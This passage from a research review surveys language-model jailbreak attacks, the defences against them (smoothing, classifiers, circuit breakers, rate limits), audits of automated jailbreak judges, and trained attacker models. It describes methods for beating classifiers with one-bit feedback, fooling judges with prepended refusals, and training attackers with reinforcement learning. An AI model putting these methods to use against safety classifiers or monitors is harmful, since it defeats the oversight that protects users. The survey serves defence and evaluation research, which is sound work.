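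The defence needs N times as many queries, though even two copies cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 52% to about 3%. It can also make answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. According to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), character changes can make an ordinary request unintelligible to the model. The paper proposes voting over rewrites that keep the meaning, such as translations and summaries.

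Pratap and colleagues later tested whether such defences stop fluent jailbreaks. They gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM, rewriting and two related methods. Erase-and-Check deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. Self-denoising hides some of the tokens, has the target model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several copies made this way. Even without a defence, four of the six models refused every prompt. The table gives success rates in per cent for the other two models and the average for all six.

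| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| Self-denoising | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Rewriting | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |

No defence lowered the average success rate by more than three points, and in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence the success rate was higher than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* provides some independent support. Breaking words into unusual smaller tokens reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Safety training may work less well on text that looks slightly broken.

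The perplexity filter flagged none of the audit's prompts, so it can't have changed any answers, yet their success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%. Something else, perhaps randomness in the answers, must have caused the 13-point drop. A similar cause could explain SmoothLLM's 14-point rise on the same model. The main finding, that these defences gave little protection on average, doesn't depend on the Phi-4 comparison. The audit was a lenient test of the defences, since nobody had optimised the prompts against any of them.

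### Hiding the score

A provider can withhold token probabilities, so that attackers see only the model's text and can't use a grey-box search on it directly. This doesn't affect ordinary chat users, but developers lose a useful measure of the model's confidence. PAIR's results show that attackers can often jailbreak a model using only its text.

Misleading signs of success could also disrupt a search. Robey and colleagues found this by accident. When they changed many characters in a prompt, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges counted that reply as a jailbreak. An attacker using such a judge would stop at a useless prompt. A defender could produce misleading replies deliberately, but some ordinary users would trigger the defence by mistake and receive them instead of a clear answer or refusal.

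Withholding the probabilities makes jailbreak prompts harder to find, but the prompts still work. Suppose 50 of a million possible phrasings would get the bakery chatbot to reveal its recipe. An attacker who discovers one by luck, or finds it on a similar open model, can use it even if the probabilities are hidden. To make the recipe safer against that attacker, the defender has to stop the phrasings from working.

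Researchers learned this lesson on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to an image's pixels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left the attacker without a useful gradient.

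A defence can make its gradients useless to an attacker in several ways. It can include a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. If brightness values of 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, a small change in brightness has no effect and the gradient is zero, although a slightly larger change might still fool the classifier. A defence can also alter the image at random, so that the gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it can pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

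Athalye and colleagues overcame six of the seven defences completely and one partly, using attacks that worked despite missing or unreliable gradients. Classifiers using those six defences were at most 9% accurate under attack, although some of the original papers had combined the defences with other protections. In the same study, a classifier trained to answer correctly on attacks generated during training, a method called adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy. Its gradients still worked, so its resistance was more likely to be real. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that obfuscating the gradient makes successful changes to the image harder to find but does not remove them.

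Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence only hides its weakness. One is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them, even though gradients give the attacker more information. Another is that random sampling finds successful inputs where a gradient search finds none. Other researchers then began to treat defences without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list doesn't cover every case, so passing it doesn't show that a defence is sound.

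SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence, changes its input at random, as some of those image defences did. It then takes a majority vote over the model's responses to the altered copies. The vote has no gradient, so for their adaptive test Robey and colleagues attacked a smooth approximation of the defence and tried the resulting prompts on the real one. These prompts did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. SmoothLLM may be robust to suffixes, or the approximation may have been too poor to find prompts that work against it.

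### Changing the target's behaviour

Adversarial training would be the natural way to remove weaknesses from a chat model, but it needs a fresh supply of attacks throughout training. A few gradient calculations can produce an attack on images, while a GCG attack can take hours. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* therefore mixed harmful prompts written by people into a small model's training instead. GCG still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. Also training the model away from harmful answers made it repeat the same word whatever the prompt. Training only on refusals soon made the model refuse harmless requests too.

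Nasr and colleagues draw the same conclusion from image research. Training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones. Only training that optimises new attacks throughout has made models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

Circuit breakers divert the model's activations when they begin to represent harmful content, so an answer can break down even after the model has agreed to give it. This addresses a problem with refusal training, which mostly affects how an answer begins. Geisler and colleagues partly overcame this defence by scoring whole answers. Derya and Sunar cite a separate attack that succeeded on every request with both released circuit-breaker models. That attack altered embeddings directly, so it required access to the weights and is weaker evidence of what a chat user could do.

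A newer defence, by Obidov and colleagues, works without changing the model's weights. A small added network takes the model's activations partway through its processing of a prompt, turns them into one extra vector, and inserts it into the next stage. They trained the network so that the model refuses harmful prompts and helps with harmless ones. The vector depends on the prompt, unlike a fixed warning placed before every request. The network runs only once per answer, so users should notice little delay. Obidov and colleagues report that the defence did better than fixed protective text, particularly on models with weak safety training and on harmless requests that look harmful. They did not test it against attacks designed specifically for this defence.

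### Classifying requests and answers

If a separate classifier flags the user's request or the model's answer, the user receives a standard refusal. When new jailbreaks appear, the provider can update the classifier without retraining the main model. But a classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that broadening what a classifier catches tends to make it block more harmless requests.

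Even a small false-positive rate affects many people. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier will flag 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 21 of every 22 flags will be mistakes.

Yin and colleagues try to detect disguised requests without having seen the disguise before. Their system makes a structured outline of the request, rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and compares the two versions. If a disguise scatters a harmful request across the prompt, the rebuilt version often differs from the original. Some jailbreaks are coherent enough to be rebuilt accurately, so a second check judges the original request directly. On the large open model Qwen 2.5 72B, the system cut the success rate from 29% to 10% on one set of jailbreaks and from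 15% to 0.1% on a set of requests disguised as code. It wrongly flagged 2.2% and 1.6% of the prompts in two sets of harmless requests. The checks run while the target model writes its answer, and users receive the answer once both the checks and the answer are finished.

Other detectors use the target's activations instead of the text. GCG-based attacks on Llama 3 8B had a reported success rate of 0% against one of these, JBShield. When Derya and Sunar adapted GCG to JBShield, the success rate averaged 46% over five configurations, with a maximum of 53%. They then built a replacement based on refusal signals from several layers and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computing. This is one of the stronger recent results for a defence because it comes from an adaptive test. But the same two researchers designed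 both the defence and the attack, and outsiders might find a better attack.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack had succeeded against leading companies' classifiers. The attack used one bit of feedback per query, which indicated whether the classifier had flagged it.

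### Limiting repetition

A search needs repeated attempts, so a provider can limit how many queries an account may send or suspend accounts that appear to be running a search. Rate limits hinder some searches far more than others. At 100 queries an hour, GCG's 256,000 evaluations would take about 107 days, while PAIR's maximum of 90 queries per request would take less than an hour. Rate limits also inconvenience developers with legitimate reasons to send many queries, including those who test models for safety.

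Suspension can be based on how many of a user's queries are flagged, which a single-query classifier does not take into account. Suppose again that a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. An ordinary user who sends 100 requests should expect about two flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 29,000. A search that sends 100 queries and has half of them flagged would receive 50 flags, so the count would clearly distinguish it from ordinary use.

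Real errors aren't independent, though. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may ask borderline questions all day and be flagged many times without doing anything wrong. Automatic suspension would hurt these users most, and they may also lose access to their earlier work. Counting flags per account can also miss an attacker who uses several accounts.

Still, the one-bit attack gives some support for this kind of monitoring. It was hard to stop by looking at individual conversations, but its search set off many flags. Davies and colleagues conclude that providers need to monitor queries in batches as well as one by one. The cost of such attacks on commercial models depends on each company's service.

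Monitoring a single conversation is harder if each message looks harmless. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that added up evidence over four turns and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. It raised no alarm in 87.9% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak. The threshold method is mathematically the best available if harmful turns raise the total on average, but in these conversations they mostly didn't.

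### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In the broadest adaptive test, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. For each defence they chose the automated attack they expected to work best, so they didn't try every method on every defence. They also checked successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited scoring errors.

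Only two of the 12 tests were about jailbreaks, and the other ten were about prompt injection, where the hidden instructions come from someone other than the user. Injection defences must keep the model on the user's task, even if the injected instruction would be harmless as an ordinary request. The table separates the two problems.

| Problem | Defence | What it does | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
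| Jailbreak | Robust Prompt Optimization | Adds an optimised protective text | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Jailbreak | Circuit Breakers | Diverts harmful internal processing | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Injection | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Injection | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | Search | Over 95% |
| Injection | StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
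| Injection | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Injection | Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Search | Over 90% each |
| Injection | PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Injection | MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Injection | Data Sentinel | Tests the text on a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Measured differently |

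Nasr and colleagues measured how accurately a model defended by Data Sentinel performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. Its accuracy was over 80%, about the same as with no defence.

These rates can be much higher than the original ones. Existing injection prompts had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. MELON also shows the limits of secrecy. Its secret instruction gave some protection, but the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% with it.

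Participants in a competition held by Nasr and colleagues produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison somewhat favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. All of these results come from prompt injection, so they are little evidence of how well people would do against jailbreak defences.

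The study's evidence on jailbreaks therefore comes from only two of its 12 defences, one protective text and one training method. Attacks on both had success rates of at least 96% on HarmBench, which agrees with other tests of circuit breakers, including those with trained attackers. The table doesn't give a reliable ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's way of testing. Requests, models and measures therefore differ, and they say that the scores aren't necessarily comparable.

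### What a higher cost is worth

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed large budgets and did not study how hard each defence was to break. A success rate of 100% therefore doesn't show whether the attack took little effort or a lot, which someone deciding whether to install a defence would want to know.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* contains an early argument for considering how much computation an attack needs. Attacks on images usually have to keep the changes small, but a jailbreak prompt can contain any text, so the practical limit is how many times the attacker can run the model. The researchers therefore see value in a defence that greatly increases the number of runs needed, even if an attacker with enough computing power could still break it. They also regard resistance to attackers with full access to the model as an aspiration rather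 than a requirement. Apple's Face ID, for example, depends partly on keeping its model secret. An attacker who has a model's weights can also train its refusals away, so stopping their prompts may not achieve much.

Robey and colleagues compare the 256,000 queries GCG uses to find one suffix with the 20 or fewer that SmoothLLM uses to defend against it. But that comparison leaves out other users' requests. The attacker runs the search once, while the provider has to protect every request without knowing which ones are attacks. A service that receives ten million requests a day would need 90 million extra queries to run SmoothLLM with ten copies. Running SmoothLLM only on suspicious prompts would take far fewer, if the provider could identify those prompts reliably.

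How much protection a higher search cost gives also depends on how often the attacker has to pay it. If a search costs $10,000 and produces a prompt that works for one request, few people will bother. If the prompt works for 10,000 requests, the cost is $1 each, and the attacker can share the prompt with people who could not have run the search themselves. A provider can limit this reuse by finding and blocking the prompt, which makes the attacker start again. Expensive searches and quick detection could therefore give useful protection together, even when neither would be enough alone.

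## Whether the score measures harm, 2024 to 2026

A 98% success rate is evidence against a defence only if the successes were counted correctly. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, but many studies produce thousands of responses and rely on a program, called a judge, to count the successes. Since 2024, researchers have tried to agree on common requests and judges, and have tested how well the judges' verdicts match people's.

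### Three benchmarks from 2024

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier papers had tested jailbreaks in at least nine different ways, so their success rates weren't comparable. When researchers counted successes by searching for refusal phrases, the length at which they cut off the target's response could change the success rate by up to 30%, presumably because a longer response is more likely to contain one of those phrases.

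HarmBench fixes the response length at 512 tokens and supplies 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. Another 100 come with background text, such as details about a particular person, so that the answer would be hard to find elsewhere. A model adds little danger by giving an answer that anyone can find in minutes. In a small test, one of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several collections. The search found answers to half of the requests from Zou and colleagues' benchmark, but to none of those with background text.

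HarmBench also includes a judge, a Llama 2 model trained to label responses. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 93% of about 600 responses, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 70% for a phrase search. The judge counts a response as a success if the target model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the result contains errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability, because a weak model that complies but writes a broken program is no safer by training than a strong model that writes a working one.

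Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how useful a response is instead. Their judge records whether the response refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the score as

z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8.

If the bakery chatbot only recommends good lemons and careful mixing, its answer might get s = 1 and c = 3, for a score of 0.25. A full recipe with exact quantities might get 5 for both, for a score of 1. The recipe would also score 1 if the chatbot had invented the quantities, because the judge rates whether the answer is convincing and can't test whether the recipe works.

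Souly and colleagues found that earlier ways of counting successful jailbreaks greatly overstated their number compared with human judgements. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make the target model less capable, so it may agree to a request and then answer it badly.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones (*Same Attack, Different Judge*, 2026). Researchers can use the benign requests to check whether a judge or defence also flags innocent users. The benchmark includes 300 labelled responses for comparing judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) later used these responses for an audit.

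These benchmarks made studies easier to compare but didn't settle what counts as a successful jailbreak. HarmBench can count a program that doesn't work as a success. StrongREJECT is stricter about vague answers, but it can still pass a false answer that sounds confident.

### Counting useless answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A phrase search counted 96% of these attempts as successes, while a Qwen 3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that in 31 of them the model had just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

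*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes complying with a request from producing something that could cause harm. In one test, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged the story for violence, and two others dismissed it as parody.

The researchers gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, all produced with GCG suffixes. One researcher also labelled every response. The table shows success rates in per cent.

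| Who judged | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench judge | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The human labels show almost no difference between the two models, but a paper that used the HarmBench judge could report that Llama 3 was safer, and one that used the moderation service could report that it was less safe. Most of the successes that the HarmBench judge missed on Llama 3 were answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation service, which receives only the response, flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

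The pass rate also depended on the threshold. One judge rated the responses from 1 to 5, and 4.6% passed with a threshold of 3, but only 1.3% with a threshold of 5. The human labels are only a reference point, because one person assigned them and couldn't check every claim in the responses.

These differences would be easier to interpret if papers defined harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from an earlier paper or left it to the judge.

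### An audit of 6,642 flagged responses

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels to test how judges perform on responses to real attacks. They attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests and five methods: repeating the plain request, GCG with and without the REINFORCE objective, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request.

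People rated each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used a labelling service for the other 4,272. They rechecked 90 of the service's labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. As in HarmBench, the labels measure whether the model tried to comply, so a harmful label doesn't mean the answer would work.

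Schwinn and colleagues then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge. They used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem, since JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses was at best 0.64.

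Having the judges vote didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, one of the four was right only 17% of the time. On some requests the judges nearly always agreed with one another but disagreed with the people.

The paper contains an error about whether most responses were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives these as 78% and 22%, when the counts imply 22% and 78%. The counts are almost certainly right, since they add up to the total and the paper also describes fewer responses at each higher rating.

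The researchers labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, to avoid labelling huge numbers of refusals. People agreed with the judge on about 22% of these responses and disagreed on the other 78%. These shares would vary with the mix of attacks and models, so they aren't a general measure of StrongREJECT's accuracy.

This selection also makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary output. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 900 plain refusals and 55 of 100 difficult responses. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but 55% on the difficult responses. HarmBench's 93% and the audit's near-chance results can therefore both be correct. But a success rate depends heavily on the difficult responses, so the audit still gives reason to doubt reported success rates. The audit can't show how much harm the StrongREJECT judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses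 that the judge had rated safe.

The errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. This is an example of judge exploitation, in which an attack raises the judge's score without making the response more harmful. Best-of-N does this as a side effect of giving the judge many chances to make a mistake. An attack with the REINFORCE objective could do it more directly, since it optimises the judge's score.

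As a partial remedy, Schwinn and colleagues propose testing only with the 41 requests that judges assessed most accurately, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is automatic, because they picked the requests by that same accuracy. The smaller test could also leave out kinds of harm that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

### Judges that miss harm

Other audits found judges making the opposite mistake. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.

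| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 84% | 97% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89% | 6% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to act as judges. If 100 of 200 responses were harmful, the HarmBench judge would flag about 117 and the smallest Qwen model about 7, so the same attack would have a measured success rate of 58% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have improved the small models' recall.

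Gao also added harmless text around harmful responses, for example by putting a refusal in front. At least one of four such additions reversed 57% to 100% of the general models' correct verdicts, but only 3% of the HarmBench judge's. Mazeika and colleagues had tested their judge on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, which may explain why it did better. However, Gao reversed 21 of 30 of the judge's verdicts by using GCG with access to its weights.

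Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 100 JailbreakBench responses in different styles. When the responses read like stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard, the most accurate of four judges on the original responses, missed every harmful response when the researchers added harmless text before and after it.

Both studies edited responses that a target had already written. They show that such text can fool a judge, but they don't measure how often a target under attack would write it. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found much smaller effects than Gao's study. Comments that changed only the tone of a response reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for each of the other judges. The two studies used different judges and different additions. Unlike a change of tone, a refusal placed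 before an answer makes a false claim about what follows.

The choice of responses partly explains why the audits found opposite errors. Schwinn and colleagues started with responses that a judge had flagged, so they could find that judge's false alarms but none of its misses. Gao disguised harmful text, as did Eiras and colleagues, and this mainly produces misses. All of these researchers tested the HarmBench judge, and the results show how much the choice matters. The first row follows from the precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports, and the last from the error counts of Wan and colleagues.

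| Study | Responses | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench | 3% | 16% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | 12% | 22% |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same 100 as stories | 36% | 14% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 from GCG attacks | 44% | 0.6% |

The judge flagged so few harmless responses in the last test because most of them were plain refusals. It missed so many harmful ones partly because it was stricter than the annotator about what counted as misinformation. A judge therefore has no single error rate that researchers can apply to a new study.

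### How small errors add up

Even a rare error matters if an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the target never complies. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

1 − 0.99ᴷ.

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 50 and 99.4% for 512. A study that allowed 512 attempts per request would therefore report almost complete success even if the model never produced anything harmful. To keep the false success rate below 5% over 512 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 10,000, and a validation set of 600 responses is far too small to measure such a low rate.

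Real errors aren't independent. A judge might wrongly flag most answers to one request and hardly any to another. The false successes would then affect fewer requests than independent errors would.

Researchers can correct for false alarms by having people read a sample of flagged responses. If p is the judge's precision and a request has k flagged responses, the chance that at least one of them is really harmful is

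1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

again assuming independent errors. With a precision of 30%, one flagged response gives a corrected success rate of 30%, and five give 83%. For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* averages this chance over all requests, and its attack still did better than the method it builds on after the correction.

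Suppose three requests have zero, one and five flagged responses. The uncorrected success rate is 67%, and the corrected rate is 38%, the average of 0%, 30% and 83%. Gao suggests a simpler method, multiplying the uncorrected rate by the precision, which gives 20%. However, this treats the request with five flagged responses as if it had only one.

The 83% is too high if the five responses resemble each other. If the bakery chatbot gives the same vague recipe five times and the judge makes the same mistake each time, five flagged responses are no better evidence than one. The precision estimate is also uncertain. If people read 100 flagged responses and find 30 harmful, the true precision could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, which puts the corrected rate for five flagged responses between 69% and 92%.

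Precision also changes with the target. If a is the share of responses that are really harmful, then

precision = (recall · a) / (recall · a + false-positive rate · (1 − a)).

For a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the result is:

| Responses that are really harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

The better a model resists an attack, the larger the share of reported successes that are false. Applying the precision measured on an easy target to a well-defended one would greatly overstate the attack's success, so each combination of attack and target needs its own human check.

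### Feedback or repetition

When a search makes many attempts, some of its real successes may come from repetition alone rather than feedback. Best-of-N, a jailbreak method that Hughes and colleagues presented in 2024, is a useful comparison because none of its attempts depends on the result of an earlier one. It makes random changes to the characters of a request, sends many altered copies, and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. If a search with feedback does no better than Best-of-N with the same number of attempts, the feedback may have added nothing.

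Measuring the chance of success per attempt can separate these effects, which the total number of successes can't do. Suppose one attack has a 1% chance on every attempt. Another starts at 1%, but feedback raises its chance to 5% after 50 attempts. After 100 attempts, the attack without feedback has a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once, and the one with feedback has a 95% chance. Both totals rise steadily, so a researcher who looked only at them might conclude that the search helped in both cases. Sampling several responses to prompts from early and late in the search would reveal the difference.

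Beyer and colleagues did this kind of analysis in 2025 and found that many attacks barely raise the chance of a harmful response as they optimise. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Beyer's group explains this by saying that the attacks mostly stop the model from refusing and don't make the content more harmful. This fits the roughly level human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although those cover only flagged responses. The finding doesn't apply to every attack, as the gains from the REINFORCE objective show.

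Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending each of 50 requests, unchanged, to a small Llama 2 model 100 times. They used the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. No judge recorded a success when each request was tried once. With 100 attempts per request, the judges' results for the same experiment differed widely, as the table shows.

| How the researchers counted | Requests with a success |
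|---|---|
| Phrase search | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen 3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | About 42% |

Some responses that passed the phrase search were incoherent text containing words from the request. But the last two rows suggest many of the successes were real, although the researcher who read the responses followed no written criteria. None of the eight attacks in the same study scored above 30% on this model with the Qwen 3 judge, but they had far fewer attempts, so they may be better per attempt. The result agrees with what Chouldechova and colleagues found about plain repetition.

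The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a fictional-scenario attack one response per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack scored 64% and the fictional scenario 32%. When both were allowed up to five responses, the fictional scenario scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. They also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. They didn't repeat the experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance.

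### What a sound report states

If researchers claim that a new search succeeded on 60 of 100 requests, readers need to know how many attempts each request had, when the search stopped, and what score counted as a success. The researchers should give the judge's exact version and instructions, and state whether they measured agreement, an attempt to comply, or usable harmful content. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend sending the unchanged requests with the same settings and number of attempts. If 55 succeed that way, the search has added little.

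People should label random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses for each attack and target. The flagged sample gives the judge's precision, which is needed to correct the score, and the unflagged sample shows how much harm the judge missed. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting the annotators' relevant expertise as well, because an annotator who can't tell whether code works may accept a useless answer.

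The judge used to score the final results should also be different from the one that guides the search. HarmBench supplies a separate judge for optimisation and forbids optimising against the one that counts successes. Mazeika and colleagues introduced this rule partly because PAIR and TAP had used the same judge for both.

A second judge doesn't remove the problem if it has the same weaknesses as the first. On the human-labelled responses, HarmBench's two judges made 51 and 41 errors, and 26 of these were on the same responses. Independent errors would have coincided only three or four times, though Mazeika and colleagues consider the overlap small enough. A search that finds ways to fool one judge could therefore fool the other fairly often, so people still need to read some of the responses.

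## Trained attackers and agent-written algorithms, 2025 to 2026

A GCG or PAIR attack starts from scratch on each new request, even if the attacker has already succeeded on many similar ones. Using one suffix for all requests avoids the repeated work, but the suffix can't adapt to each request. Researchers have therefore trained attacker models to write a suitable prompt for any request. Training takes a lot of computing, but the model can then write each prompt in seconds.

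### Learning from saved searches

An early attacker of this kind was trained on suffixes that GCG discards. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, noticed that GCG tests many suffixes and keeps only the one with the lowest loss. On a small Llama 2 chat model, that suffix worked for 20% of 30 requests. When they tried every suffix from the same searches, at least one worked for 77%. The lowest-loss suffix can fail because the loss covers the whole target sentence, so it can be low even if the first word is still improbable. A model that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing.

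Liao and Sun then trained a language model on the successful suffixes for 318 requests. On 100 other requests, at least one of 257 suffixes from this generator worked on Llama 2 99% of the time. A single shared GCG suffix worked 39% of the time, but trying 257 suffixes saved from the shared search raised that to 94%. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many suffixes, and the generator added five points. Its main advantage was speed, since it took seven minutes and the shared search took six hours. The seven minutes exclude the training and the GCG searches on 445 requests that supplied its data.

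Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained an attacker model to write readable suffixes. Their method alternates between searching for natural-sounding suffixes that make an agreeing answer more likely and training the attacker on the suffixes found. The search takes its candidates from the attacker's predictions, so a better attacker also improves the next search. It uses the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. Once trained, the attacker writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while earlier methods needed 20 minutes to several hours.

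Neither attacker learns after training, so if a developer changes the target, the attacker keeps writing the kind of suffix that worked before. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* includes a later test of AmpleGCG on newer models, with 512 suffixes per request and a stricter judge. AmpleGCG succeeded on 23% of 60 requests against Qwen 2.5 7B, 2% against Llama 3 8B, and none against any of the defended models.

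### Rewards from the target's answers

Reinforcement learning can train an attacker on the target's actual responses. Paulus and colleagues had tried this but did not get an effective attacker. One difficulty is that an attacker at the start of training almost never succeeds against a well-defended model. If it writes four prompts for a request and each has a 1% chance of success, all four fail 96% of the time, leaving it no successful prompt to learn from.

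Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, dealt with this in three stages. They first trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 examples of jailbreak prompts with written reasoning. They then rewarded it for prompts that kept to the request and differed from one another. They used a target's answers only in the last stage, and these came from copies of the target that they had made less safe. The attacker started with the weakest copy and moved to stronger ones. If 30% of prompts succeed against a weakened copy, all four attempts fail only 24% of the time. *Auto-RT* (2025) had used a weakened target for the same reason a few months earlier. When Guo and colleagues trained the attacker directly against the unweakened model, the rewards didn't rise steadily.

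In the last stage, the reward is 0 for a failed prompt and 1 for a successful one, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 if the successful prompt is unlike the others written for the same request. The bonus is meant to stop the attacker from repeating one trick, as the question writer of Perez and colleagues did with the word "invisible". The training algorithm compares each prompt's reward with its group's average and makes prompts with above-average rewards more likely.

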